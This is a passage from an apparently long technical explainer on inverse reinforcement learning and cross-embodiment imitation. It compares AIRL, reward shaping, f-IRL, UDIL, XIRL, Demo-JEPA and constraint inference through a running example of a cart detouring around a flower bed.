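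The learner then looks for the reward that makes the recordings most probable. It starts with a guess, works out how the demonstrator would behave under that reward, and compares the prediction with the recordings. It raises the reward where the demonstrator went more often than predicted and lowers it where the demonstrator went less often.

Suppose the cart's wheels can cross soil, and the only two routes are the detour and the bed. If the first guess at the reward is 10 for the gate and −1 for each move, crossing earns 4 more than going round, so the model gives the detour a probability of only 2%. To make a recording of the detour more probable, the inference adds a penalty for the bed. A penalty of 4 raises the probability to 50%, and a penalty of 8 raises it to 98%. If every recording goes round, increasing the penalty always makes the recordings slightly more probable, so the data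 alone can't determine its size and the regulariser has to.

If the wheels sink, the detour has probability 1 whatever the penalty, so the recording contains no information about the plants.

This method is simple when there are only two routes, but in a large environment no program can add up the probabilities of all possible trajectories, so later methods estimate the sum from samples.

### How AIRL learns a reward

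Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the sum by training a discriminator against the learner's policy. The general scheme resembles GAIfO, but AIRL uses the demonstrator's actions as well as its states, and an output near 1 now marks the demonstrator's behaviour instead of the learner's. The discriminator also has a fixed form:

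D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)].

Here π(a | s) is the learner's own probability of taking action a, which is already known, so training D adjusts only f. The training rounds follow GAIfO's pattern, except that the learner acts in the demonstrator's environment. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The second term is the maximum-entropy bonus for randomness.

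Once training succeeds in Ho and Ermon's method, the discriminator D is ½ everywhere, as in GAIfO, so there is no reward to reuse in a new environment. In AIRL, D can be ½ only if exp f(s, a) equals πᴱ(a | s), the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s. After training, f(s, a) is therefore log πᴱ(a | s), which still shows which actions the demonstrator preferred.

An earlier method, GAN-GCL, applied a similar discriminator to whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found its estimates too noisy to be useful, and GAN-GCL failed on all but the simplest of their four standard tasks. When the dynamics stayed the same, AIRL did about as well as Ho and Ermon's method. On the Ant task, AIRL scored 1,239 and Ho and Ermon's method scored 1,359.

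AIRL only approximates maximum-entropy inference during training. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) shows that AIRL's updates match those of the maximum-entropy method only once the policy and the discriminator are both optimal.

### Reward shaping

The function f explains the demonstrator's behaviour under the demonstrator's dynamics, but it may be a poor guide under other dynamics. The reason is *reward shaping*, which adds to a reward a term that changes its values but leaves the best policy unchanged under the original dynamics. The standard form is

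r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ gives each state a number. Each state's potential counts for the agent when it enters the state and against it when it leaves, so the added terms cancel along any route except at its two ends. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes the best policy. They also showed that no other kind of change is safe for someone who doesn't know the dynamics. An inference method that sees only the best behaviour therefore cannot tell r from r̂ unless the designer restricts the kinds of reward it may consider.

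Shaping can make an inferred reward rule out a shortcut. Suppose a demonstrator starts at A and wants to reach a goal. Going right leads there through D, and going left leads there through E and F. Each move has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the potentials are 5 at D, −5 at E and zero elsewhere. The table gives the true reward, the shaped reward, and the f that AIRL would learn from a demonstrator that goes right 73% of the time.

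| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | AIRL's f |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" from A, to D | −1 | 4 | −0.31 |
| D to goal | −1 | −6 | 0 |
| "Left" from A, to E | −1 | −6 | −1.31 |
| E to F | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| F to goal | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total for "right"** | **−2** | **−2** | **−0.31** |
| **Total for "left"** | **−3** | **−3** | **−1.31** |
| **Total for "left" if it leads straight to the goal** | **−1** | **−6** | **−1.31** |

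All three rewards make "right" better than "left" by 1, so all three explain the demonstrator's behavior equally well. If the learner's "left" goes straight from A to the goal, its true return is −1, which is better than the −2 for going right. But the shaped reward was stored by state and action, and its entry for "left" at A is still −6. The learner compares −6 with −2 and goes right, even though the demonstrator would have preferred the shortcut.

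The potentials of 5 and −5 are arbitrary, but AIRL's f fails in the same way without them because it is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. A learner trained on it will keep going right 73% of the time, however good "left" has become. Fu and colleagues observe that this kind of reward is based on which action was best under the old dynamics, and can amount to telling the learner to mimic the demonstrator.

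A shaped reward can also lead the learner to choose actions that lose reward. In another of their examples, an agent repeatedly leaves a state S and returns to it. Action a takes it to a state where returning earns a reward of 1, and action b takes it to a state where returning earns −1. A shaped reward can instead give these rewards on departure, 1 for a and −1 for b. If the two destinations are then swapped, a learner trained on the shaped reward keeps choosing a and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

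### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's remedy is to split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The first part, g, depends only on the current state and is meant to be the reward. The second part, which uses h, has the same form as a shaping term, so h can absorb any shaping that would otherwise end up in g. After training, the designer discards h and optimises g under the learner's dynamics.

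This form fits because log πᴱ(a | s) equals the *advantage* of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total the demonstrator can expect from state s. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g can match r while h matches V. In the example, g would be −1 at A, D, E and F, and 0 at the goal. The shortcut would then earn −1 and the alternative −2, so the learner would prefer the shortcut.

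Fu and colleagues call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They state three results, all for a true reward that depends on the state alone:

- If an inferred reward also depends on the state alone, and leads to the same best policy as the true reward under the demonstrator's dynamics, then it equals the true reward plus a constant. It is therefore disentangled for all dynamics.
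- Conversely, only a reward that depends on the state alone can be disentangled for all dynamics.
- If the dynamics are deterministic and AIRL finds the best f, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which behavior is best if all runs have the same length or never end. But if runs end at the goal, a large enough bonus per step would reward the learner for delaying its arrival.

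The first and third results also require *decomposable* dynamics. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. The dynamics are decomposable if every two states are connected by a link or a chain of links.

The example with A and the goal fails this test. A can lead to D or E, which links those two, but no state links D and the goal in this way. As a result, a reward of 1 at D and 0 everywhere else explains the demonstrator's behavior perfectly. This reward depends only on the state and makes "right" better than "left" by 1. But a learner with the shortcut would still go right to collect the reward at D.

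Letting the demonstrator wait in any state would make the dynamics decomposable. Under the false reward, the demonstrator would then stay at D to keep collecting a reward of 1, so a recording of it moving on to the goal would be evidence against that reward.

The condition also matters in the garden if the cart's wheels sink in soil. No square on the cart's route then leads into the flower bed, so the bed isn't linked to the route and the theorems don't determine the bed's reward, which is the one reward the legged learner needs. Demonstrations from a machine with different dynamics, such as one that can cross soil, might supply it.

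The guarantee is weaker still when transitions are random. The proof of the first result needs all the states that can follow a given state to have the same potential. This holds if the demonstrator can choose between them, but if they are random outcomes of one action, only their average potential matters. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with equal probability, and once it reaches either of the other two, it stays there. All three states are linked, but the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

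Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This condition can't be sufficient on its own, because if each state offers only one action, the demonstrator never makes a choice and any reward explains its behaviour, whatever the rank of P − I. The theorems are therefore best supported when dynamics are deterministic and the demonstrator had real alternatives.

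AIRL can still work when the dynamics involve chance. Fu and colleagues tested it on small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 in the rest. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and that reward still led to the best policy after they changed the transition probabilities. When the learned reward depended on both the state and the action, the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

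### Wishes about actions

A reward that depends only on the state can penalise a robot for standing in a flower bed, but not for pushing a motor too hard, unless the state records the force. The same limit applies to many preferences about how a robot acts, such as that it move gently or save its battery.

Qureshi and colleagues point out that the true reward in some of the standard tests depends on more than the state. For simulated walking, it usually includes a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, so the theorems, which assume a state-only reward, don't strictly apply. In their experiments, an ant trained on AIRL's state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps.

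If the designer lets the reward depend on actions, the inferred reward can again include shaping. The −6 for "left" might reflect a real dislike of that action or the place where it used to lead. The designer cannot tell which from recordings made in one environment.

Qureshi and colleagues' own method, EAIRL, runs this risk because its reward depends on both states and actions. It replaces the freely learned h with *empowerment*, which measures how much the agent's choice of action affects the state it reaches next. The policy also gets more reward for reaching states with high empowerment, which is meant to stop it from fitting the recordings too closely. No theorem shows that EAIRL recovers the true reward, so the case for it rests on its test results.

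### A moved wall and a disabled ant

In two larger tests, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward under one set of dynamics and used it to train a new policy under another. In the first, a moving point had to reach a goal in a small maze, passing to the left of a wall during training and to the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions, and the policy from Ho and Ermon's method, favoured the old route, which the wall now blocked.

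In the second test, which used the Ant, the demonstrator ran forward on four healthy legs with its body turned sideways. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled the two front legs, so the learner had to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs. Training on AIRL's state-only reward gave an average score of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. The policy copied by Ho and Ermon's method scored −58.8, and the two versions of GAN-GCL scored −44.8 and −43.4.

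The ant found a gait that appears nowhere in the recordings, which is strong evidence that an inferred reward can separate a demonstrator's goal from its way of reaching it. The ant still got less than half the available score. In both tests, the demonstrator's method no longer worked, so copying it was bound to fail. The learner never had a choice between the old route and a shortcut, and neither demonstrator was deliberately avoiding anything.

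The tests also depended on training the learner under the demonstrator's dynamics first, in the original maze or with the healthy ant's body. That is easy in simulation, but when a person shows a robot how to pick up a cup, it would require a good model of a human arm. The dynamics corrections used in state matching don't need this, because the learner can train in its own body from the start.

### Fitting a reward by matching states

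State matching can itself be a way to infer a reward. Ni and colleagues look for a reward whose best policy visits states as often as the demonstrator does. Their method, f-IRL, first trains a policy on its current guess at the reward. A discriminator then estimates the ratio ρᴱ(s)/ρ(s) between the demonstrator's occupancy and the learner's at each state. For one common measure of the difference between them, the reward's parameters θ change in proportion to

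cov(Σ ρᴱ(sₜ)/ρ(sₜ), Σ ∇r_θ(sₜ)),

where both sums run along a trajectory and the covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories. This raises the reward on trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner.

Unlike GAIfO, f-IRL ends with a fixed reward. A policy trained from scratch on that reward should behave like the demonstrator, and Ni and colleagues tested this. With the same dynamics, such policies reached 82% of the demonstrator's score on the Ant, 88% on the Walker, 93% on the Hopper and 102% on the Half-Cheetah.

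Since the reward is fixed, a designer can optimise it for another body. On the disabled ant, f-IRL's reward led to a score of 141.1, slightly below the 145.5 from the older maximum-entropy method, which also used a state-only reward. In a further run with up to 50 recordings, f-IRL scored 232.5, but that was the best of several random starts, not an average.

Ni and colleagues suggest that a designer could write down the desired occupancy by hand, for example to rule out unsafe states. In the garden, this would mean setting the occupancy of the flower bed to zero. That would help if the learner could enter the bed during training, because the reward there would then fall. But if its training body can't enter the bed, no trajectory gives information about it, and the reward there is whatever the neural network extrapolates from other squares. A later learner with legs could find that crossing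 the bed increases its reward.

### How well the ant result has held up

Ni and colleagues also ran AIRL on the disabled ant but could not match its published score, so they copied the 130.3 from the original paper. They seem to have miscopied one figure, because their table gives −29.9 for Ho and Ermon's method on the ant, while the original paper gives that as the method's score in the maze.

They had trouble with AIRL even when the dynamics stayed the same. Despite heavy tuning, their version scored almost nothing on three of four standard bodies and 19% of the demonstrator's score on the fourth. Zhang and colleagues list seven papers from 2018 to 2022 that report poor imitation by AIRL.

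Qureshi and colleagues had more success when they reran the disabled-ant test. Their state-only AIRL earned about the same share of the available score as in the original paper.

| Experiment on the disabled ant | Reward depends on | Score | Score with true reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, Fu and colleagues | State | 130.3 | 315.5 | 41% |
| AIRL, Qureshi and colleagues | State | 175.5 | 432.7 | 41% |
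| AIRL, Qureshi and colleagues | State and action | 46.1 | 432.7 | 11% |
| EAIRL, Qureshi and colleagues | State and action | 348.4 | 432.7 | 81% |
| Maximum entropy, Ni and colleagues | State | 145.5 | 315.5 | 46% |
| f-IRL, Ni and colleagues | State | 141.1 | 315.5 | 45% |

The shares in the last two rows are rough, because Ni and colleagues used a different training algorithm from the one behind the 315.5.

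The results support the claim that an inferred reward can transfer a task to a damaged body. They give less support to the advice to use state-only rewards. Restricting AIRL's reward to states helped a great deal, but EAIRL did about twice as well with a reward on states and actions. EAIRL also did better in Qureshi and colleagues' maze, though by a smaller margin. After the wall moved, it scored −7.0, compared with −8.1 for state-only AIRL, −19.3 for AIRL with actions and −5.0 for the true reward. So a reward that isn't guaranteed to transfer to all dynamics may still work well for the change at hand, especially if the true reward penalizes actions.

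Venuto, Precup and colleagues tested other changes to the ant in *oIRL* (2020), doubling the length of all its legs in one test and shortening a single leg in the other. AIRL scored −11.6 with the longer legs, compared with 142.9 for training on the true reward, and 134.3 with the shortened leg, compared with 335.4. Their own method, which divides a task among several smaller policies, did little better, scoring −1.7 and 167.1 with four policies.

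Venuto and colleagues got the poor score of −11.6 by running the policy trained on the ordinary ant, unchanged, on the altered bodies, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward carried over. If anything, the result supports inferring a reward and training again, because a policy that suits one set of legs can be useless on another.

### Changing the training algorithm

Zhang and colleagues attribute some of AIRL's poor record to a change in its training algorithm. Many later papers replaced the original with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns faster because it reuses old data. SAC in effect adds a second bonus for randomness to the one already in AIRL's training reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAC's bonus gets into the inferred reward and makes it depend on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics.

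They found that SAC imitated well under unchanged dynamics, as long as the policy trained for several rounds after each discriminator update, but that the rewards it produced transferred badly. They therefore infer the reward with another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and then use SAC to train the new policy in the new environment.

This may partly explain why Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ant result, since they had rebuilt AIRL with SAC for their other experiments. It doesn't fully explain their failures under unchanged dynamics, where Zhang and colleagues got SAC to work. AIRL appears to be sensitive to training details that its theorems don't cover, so a designer who uses it should check that the inferred reward can train a fresh policy before relying on that reward for a new body.

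Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on three changes of maze, the disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long. They report that in all five tests it did better than every alternative, including Hoshino and colleagues' method, a variant of AIRL that also reuses old data. Its scores came close to those from training on the true reward. Rewards saved at six different points late in training transferred about equally well, so the result didn't depend on exactly when training stopped.

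The long-legged ant comes closest to a learner with extra abilities, since it can take longer strides than the demonstrator could. Unlike Venuto and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained a new policy for the longer legs, and the ant learned to run. But the demonstrator had no reason to avoid long strides, so the inferred reward only had to favor moving forward.

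## The case for matching only what matters to the task

A learner can match some features of the demonstrator's state and let the rest differ. In the garden, it might match how far across the garden the cart got and ignore the route. Supporters of this approach treat the choice between copying and acting differently as a matter of degree. A learner that matches every feature copies the demonstrator's states in full, while one that matches only the final position is close to pursuing a goal in its own way. The features worth matching are the *task-relevant features*, the parts of the state that the demonstrator's reward depends on.

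Franzmeyer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to match only the features that matter to the task. If the reward depends on only a few features, the reward-inference step needs only the two agents' occupancies over transitions in those features. A learner with different joints then doesn't need a counterpart for the demonstrator's knees. But the learner isn't given a list of the right features, and the methods differ mainly in where that list comes from.

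### Choosing features from the recordings

Franzmeyer and colleagues' method, UDIL (unsupervised cross-domain imitation learning), chooses the features from the recordings alone. It favours those that change in an orderly way:

1. The program collects real pairs of states from the recordings, each made up of a state and one a few frames later.
2. It makes an equal number of shuffled pairs by picking two states at random from the same recordings.
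3. For each feature, it estimates the *mutual information* between the feature's two values in a pair and the label "real" or "shuffled". This is 0 bits if the feature doesn't help to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, and 1 bit if it always gives the answer.
4. It ranks the features, adds up their scores from the top, and keeps the features that come before the total levels off.

The method has to use pairs because both sets contain the same individual states. Only the way the states follow one another differs.

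A function g then translates the learner's states into the chosen features. In the running experiments below, g is little more than a weighted sum of the learner's own features. A discriminator compares the translated transitions, from g(s) to g(s′), with the demonstrator's transitions in the chosen features. Both the policy and g are trained to fool the discriminator, whereas Torabi and colleagues' method trains only the policy to do so.

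This creates a new way to fail, because g could make almost any behaviour look like the demonstrator's. Franzmeyer and colleagues limit this by using the same g at both ends of a transition. In their example, the demonstrator's number always falls and the learner's always rises. If each end had its own function, the first could always output a high number and the second a low one, whatever the learner did. A single function can't do that, but it can reverse the learner's numbers so that they match the demonstrator's. The restriction therefore makes g depend on what the learner does, but doesn't guarantee that g preserves the direction of change. If the feature were position, a learner running backwards could in principle match a demonstrator running forwards.

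### Pushing blocks and running

The first test of UDIL uses a simulated sweeping task from *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). An agent on a flat surface has to push three blocks into a target zone. The Longstick agent is a long bar that can sweep all three at once, while the Gripper agent is a disc with two arms and often has to move them one at a time.

UDIL kept nine of the sixteen numbers that describe the state, which give the blocks' horizontal and vertical positions and their distances from the target zone. It dropped the seven that involve the agent's own position or direction. Each agent then learned from the other's demonstrations and came close to the maximum score. Both did better than with Zakka and colleagues' method, which was designed for video of several bodies. Franzmeyer and colleagues had adapted that method to use all the state features and demonstrations from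 one body.

In the main result, the learner's reward was its closeness to the average final state of the demonstrations, measured in the nine features, with no adversarial matching. In a further test, the adversarial version also did better than the adapted method for both agents, but it beat the simpler version for only one. The experiment is good evidence for dropping features, but weaker evidence for matching transitions in the features that remain.

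The second test uses three simulated runners with different bodies: the Hopper, the Walker and the Half-Cheetah. Each learned from 20 recordings of another runner. The torso's forward position had the highest mutual information for all three, which agrees with the reward used to train the demonstrators, although the program was not given that reward. The Hopper and Walker covered about 50% of the distance they cover when trained on their true rewards, and the Half-Cheetah covered about 13% of the expert's distance. These results were consistently better than those of GWIL, an earlier method that compares the two agents' behaviour without translating between their states.

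### The number of features as a dial

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested keeping three, six or all of the features. The Hopper and Half-Cheetah each learned from the other, and they generally travelled less far and less reliably as the number of features rose.

According to the paper's main text, with three features both learners lay on the floor and pushed themselves forward, while with more they kept their torsos off the ground for longer. The Half-Cheetah ran somewhat like a four-legged animal, and the Hopper hopped for a few moments before making swimming-like movements.

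The figure caption gives a different description of the Hopper with few features, which "is straight and propels itself forward using only its foot". This would be consistent with the text if the Hopper was stretched out flat, but the caption could equally describe an upright body. Both the caption and the text describe the Half-Cheetah's front as being on the ground.

Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that adjusting the number of features controls how closely the learner follows the demonstrator. With few features, the learner can develop its own strategy and perhaps outperform the demonstrator. Using many makes it copy the demonstrator's strategy, which could help if it can't solve the task with less information.

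The learners on the floor show the drawback of a low setting. The demonstrators' training reward included a smaller bonus for staying upright, but the test measured only distance, so lying down didn't lower the score. Lying down would matter to someone who wanted the robot to carry a camera. Dropping features may not be the only cause, since Franzmeyer and colleagues report that the torso's height had the second-highest mutual information. Perhaps g rescaled the learner's height so that a low torso looked like a high one. If so, keeping a feature doesn't ensure that the learner reproduces it.

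### Distance to a goal in a learned space

Zakka and colleagues start from video, with no features listed in advance. They use recordings of several bodies doing the same task to train a neural network φ that turns each image into 32 numbers, called its *embedding*.

During training, the program picks a frame from one video and finds its closest match in a second video, using a weighted average of the nearest embeddings. It then finds the closest match to that average in the first video. The error is the squared distance, in frames, between this match and the original frame. To keep the error small, the network has to give similar embeddings to frames from the same stage of the task, regardless of which body appears in them or how fast it works.

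The learner then trains on the reward

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − z*‖² / κ,

where z* is the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames and κ is a scaling constant. This reward is highest at the goal and doesn't depend on when the learner gets there, so it avoids the penalty for early arrival that comes with full state matching.

In the sweeping task, demonstration times vary widely between bodies, with the Gripper's taking 2.3 times as long as the Longstick's on average. Zakka and colleagues trained the embedding on three of the four bodies and used the resulting reward to train the fourth, repeating this for each body. The fourth body learned the task faster with this reward than with the other learned rewards they tried. In another test, a simulated robot arm learned faster with a reward learned from videos of people pushing an object than with the task's own success signal.

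The demonstrations were all successful, so they contain no examples of what to avoid. In one of Zakka and colleagues' examples, a robot arm hits a drawer instead of opening it and still earns partial reward because it has moved towards the drawer. They present this as an advantage because it guides a learner that has not yet succeeded. But the learner can also be rewarded for a collision, which would be a problem if the drawer were fragile.

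The later *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* represents each video as a graph of interactions between things before aligning the videos in time. This removes details such as texture. It also means that the designer, rather than the network, chooses some of the features by deciding to keep interactions and discard textures.

### Stating which differences count

Chen and colleagues have the designer state explicitly which differences matter by defining a loss, loss(ŝ, s), which measures how bad it is for the learner to be in state ŝ when the demonstrator would be in s. The learner's task is to keep the total loss low, and it can differ from the demonstrator in any way that doesn't affect the loss.

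The learner also has to estimate what the demonstrator would do in situations without a recording. Chen and colleagues treat this as a game against an imaginary demonstrator, which may follow any policy that gives the same average features as the recordings. It chooses the policy that is worst for the learner, and the learner chooses its own policy to make that worst case as mild as possible:

min over π̂, max over π̌, of E[Σ loss(ŝₜ, šₜ)].

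The learner follows π̂ under its own dynamics, and the imaginary demonstrator follows π̌ under the real demonstrator's dynamics. A program solves the game by starting with a few policies for each side, then repeatedly adding each side's best reply to the other's current mixture of policies until neither can improve. If the real demonstrator's policy is among those allowed, the learner's expected loss against it is no higher than the value of the game.

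The features limit what the demonstrator might do, and the loss determines which deviations matter. In the grid tests, the method stayed closer to the demonstrator than maximum margin planning, an earlier method. This held when obstacles blocked only the learner and when only the learner's moves sometimes went astray.

In another test, Chen and colleagues trained an automatic camera on 23 recorded sequences of a person filming high school basketball. They tested it on 23 others and measured how far its horizontal angle differed from the operator's. The camera matched the operator more closely than the regression methods they compared it with, and it moved more smoothly than most of them.

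The loss can treat the two agents differently. Suppose the gardener defines it as 1 for each step when the cart is at the gate and the learner isn't, plus w for each step the learner spends on the plants. A legged learner that goes round the bed at double speed has zero loss, even though it arrives before the cart. One that crosses the bed has a loss of w. Arriving before the cart doesn't reduce the loss, so any positive w is enough to keep the learner off the plants, whereas an inferred penalty had to exceed 4 to outweigh the moves saved by crossing.

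But if the gardener forgets to include the plants in the loss, w is zero and the two routes are equally good under that loss. A stated loss can protect a limit that is hard to see in the recordings, as long as someone thinks to include the limit.

### Matching objects instead of bodies

In much recent work on robot manipulation, the robot matches only features that describe what happens to the object, and its body is free to move differently from the demonstrator's. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (2026) calls object paths an efficient way to represent tasks and describes several systems that extract them from human videos.

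Methods that match only what matters to the task keep different amounts of the demonstration. *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer* (2025) reduces a human video to sparse motion traces that leave out the demonstrator's appearance and joints, then uses them to guide a robot. *Trajectory-based Diffusion from One-shot Human Video for Generalizable Manipulation* (2026) records an object's path relative to a reference object so that the camera's viewpoint doesn't matter. For some tasks it records the hand's path instead and converts it for a two-finger gripper.

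*HandMimicX* (2026) gives the robot more freedom over the path. It trains a policy in simulation to move an object to arbitrary poses, so the robot can carry out movements that aren't in the video. It still guides training with one part of the demonstrator's technique, the relation between hand and object at first contact.

A learner that doesn't have to match the demonstrator's body may still have to follow its route. If the cart carries a parcel around the flower bed, a legged learner that matches the parcel's whole path must also go around, but one that matches only the parcel's final position can walk across.

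*RE4* (2026), another method for imitating how people handle objects, explicitly states the assumption behind this approach, which is that an object's path is enough to describe the task's constraint. This is reasonable for many tasks, but it fails when the constraint concerns the body. A cook who moves a pan across a stove keeps her sleeve away from the flame. A recording of the pan's path leaves out the sleeve, so a robot arm could move the pan along the same path with its own cables in the fire.

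### Demonstrations as a series of goals

*Demo-JEPA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a demonstration as a series of future states for the learner to bring about. It is named after the joint-embedding predictive architecture, a kind of neural network that predicts the embedding of a future image instead of its pixels. The researchers expect such embeddings to leave out irrelevant detail, such as the background and the robot's appearance.

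The system has two main parts. A model of the learner's dynamics predicts the embedding that will follow from a sequence of actions. The Dreamer Predictor takes the learner's current image and two images from the demonstration, one slightly later than the other, and outputs a goal embedding for the learner. This embedding is meant to represent the change between the two demonstration images, carried out by the learner's body.

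The learner then plans by trying out many action sequences in its model, keeping those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and sampling new sequences near them. After the learner acts, the system compares the result with the goal and moves on to the next part of the demonstration only when the two are close enough, so a slow learner gets extra time.

He and colleagues used demonstrations from one type of robot arm to guide another, first in simulation and then with two physical arms. The table gives their method's average success rates alongside those of two earlier methods. VPP bases its actions on features from a video prediction model, and XSkill matches videos to a set of learned skills.

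| Tasks | Demo-JEPA | VPP | XSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar | 31% | 47% | 39% |
| Simulation, paired videos but no action training | 45% | 28% | 17% |
| Simulation, unseen | 36% | 4% | 3% |
| Real arms, familiar | 43% | 65% | 45% |
| Real arms, paired videos but no action training | 55% | 53% | 40% |
| Real arms, unseen | 25% | 0% | 5% |

Demo-JEPA was the weakest of the three on familiar tasks but clearly the best on unseen ones. Translating the goal into the learner's terms was essential, because the learner failed every task when He and colleagues used the demonstrator's future embedding directly as the goal. The learner succeeded on 42% of the unseen simulated tasks when the goal was its own future embedding from a successful run, which wouldn't be available in practice. That was only slightly more than with the translated goals.

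However, the training data determine what counts as "the same change". The Dreamer Predictor is trained on matched videos of the two arms. In simulation, He and colleagues made these by having the second arm replay the path of the first arm's hand. The system therefore learns to find the learner's version of the demonstrated path, which the learner then follows in short stages.

A legged learner trained this way would probably go round the flower bed, because each goal would be the next part of the cart's route. Demo-JEPA lets the learner choose how to move its joints and when, but gives it much less freedom over the route. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs aligned videos for training and that its dynamics model limits it on complex, high-precision tasks.

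### When the scene forces a looser match

Another way to decide how much to match is to copy as closely as the circumstances allow. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on this rule in *The Imitator Game*. In their main example, a robot watches a video of a person making tea by steeping a tea bag. If the robot has the same objects in the same places, it should repeat the motion. If the tea bag is somewhere else, it should reach the same final state by a different motion. If it has loose leaves instead, it should still make tea. If it has only matcha powder, it should serve the same purpose by mixing the powder. The robot isn't told how much its scene differs from the video.

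Human judges rated real robots running four existing models, whose training included ten demonstrations of each task. The average success rates at the four levels were 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%. XSkill, the best model at the first three levels, fell from 56% to 29% when the substitute object had to be used differently. Zhou and colleagues note that the models were not designed for the benchmark and that each task has only one substitution per level, so better methods might narrow the gap.

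Their rule loosens the match when the robot's scene makes exact copying impossible, but not because the robot has an extra ability. A legged learner in the cart's own garden could repeat the cart's route, so under the rule it would still go round. The benchmark also leaves out the fourth level for a few tasks where a substitution would be unsafe or hard to define, such as handling hazardous liquids, and a person had to identify those tasks.

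### Orderly features and wanted features

We can work out UDIL's ranking for the cart by hand. Suppose the state records the number of steps since the start, the column, the row, and whether the agent is on the plants. The real pairs are the cart's six moves, and the shuffled pairs are all 49 ordered pairs of its seven states. The two sets have equal weight.

| Feature | Values along the cart's path | Mutual information |
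|---|---|---|
| Steps since the start | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.72 bits |
| Column | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.32 bits |
| Row | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 0.25 bits |
| On the plants | no, every time | 0 bits |

The step count comes first because it always goes up by one in a real pair. A battery running down at a steady rate would score highly for the same reason. The gardener may not care about the step count at all.

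The plants come last because the cart never touches them. A feature that never changes can't help distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, so its mutual information is zero. The more faithfully a demonstrator respects a limit, the less this method can detect it. XIRL has a similar weakness, since a feature that stays the same throughout every video doesn't help match one stage of the task with another.

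Suppose the designer keeps the top two features, the step count and the column. A legged learner can wait at the start for two steps, walk through the flower bed and stop at the gate. It is in the same column as the cart at every step, so it matches perfectly. A learner that follows the cart's route also matches perfectly, so the two features don't favour either route. Dropping the row permits every shortcut that differs from the cart's route only in the row, including the one through the flowers.

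Adding the row fixes this, but the learner then has to copy the cart's exact position at every step. The gardener may want a quick walk round the bed, which means keeping the plants feature and ignoring the step count. Choosing how many features to keep can't achieve this, because the step count ranks first and the plants rank last, so any cut-off that includes the plants also includes the step count.

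This is a problem for choosing features automatically from how they change, not for matching only some features in general, which worked well when only the blocks' positions mattered. Even in that case, a person had already chosen the 16 numbers that described the state, and none of them described anything fragile.

Franzmeyer and colleagues note that their method can fail if the demonstrator makes all transitions equally often or if the agent can't observe the whole state, and that the right number of features may be hard to find in more complex settings. More fundamentally, they warn that "the risk of learning incorrect policies remains" because the problem is under-defined. The designer can add the plants to the list by hand, but must first know that the gardener cares about them.

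## Whether the demonstrator declined the shortcut or could not take it

Unless the cart could have driven through the flowers, its detour is not evidence that the gardener cares about them. Similarly, if a driver takes the long way round while a bridge is closed, her detour doesn't show what she thinks of the bridge. If the bridge is open, her detour needs another explanation, such as a toll.

### What the detour is worth as evidence

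Under the first hypothesis about the gardener, the only penalty is 1 per move. Under the second, there is also a penalty of 10 for entering the bed. Suppose the only routes are the six-move detour and the two-move crossing, and the gardener follows the maximum-entropy rule, choosing each route with probability proportional to exp(return), where the return is the route's total reward. This rule is still in use, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). The reward for reaching the gate is the same on both routes, so it cancels out.

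| | No penalty for the bed | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the detour | −6 | −6 |
| Return of the crossing | −2 | −12 |
| Probability of the detour if the cart can cross | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| Probability of the detour if the cart cannot cross | 1 | 1 |

The first probability, for instance, is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻²) = 0.018. By Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by the ratio of the two probabilities. If the cart can cross, the ratio is 0.998 / 0.018, or about 55, and an observer who began with even odds ends up 98% sure of the penalty. If the cart cannot cross, the ratio is 1, so the observer learns nothing about the bed.

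The ratio of 55 depends on how reliably the gardener picks the better route. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as exp(β × return), where a larger β means a more careful demonstrator. The calculation above uses β = 1. The ratio would be only 8 with β = 0.5 and about 3,000 with β = 2. A detour by someone who steers carelessly is therefore weak evidence, even if the cart could have crossed.

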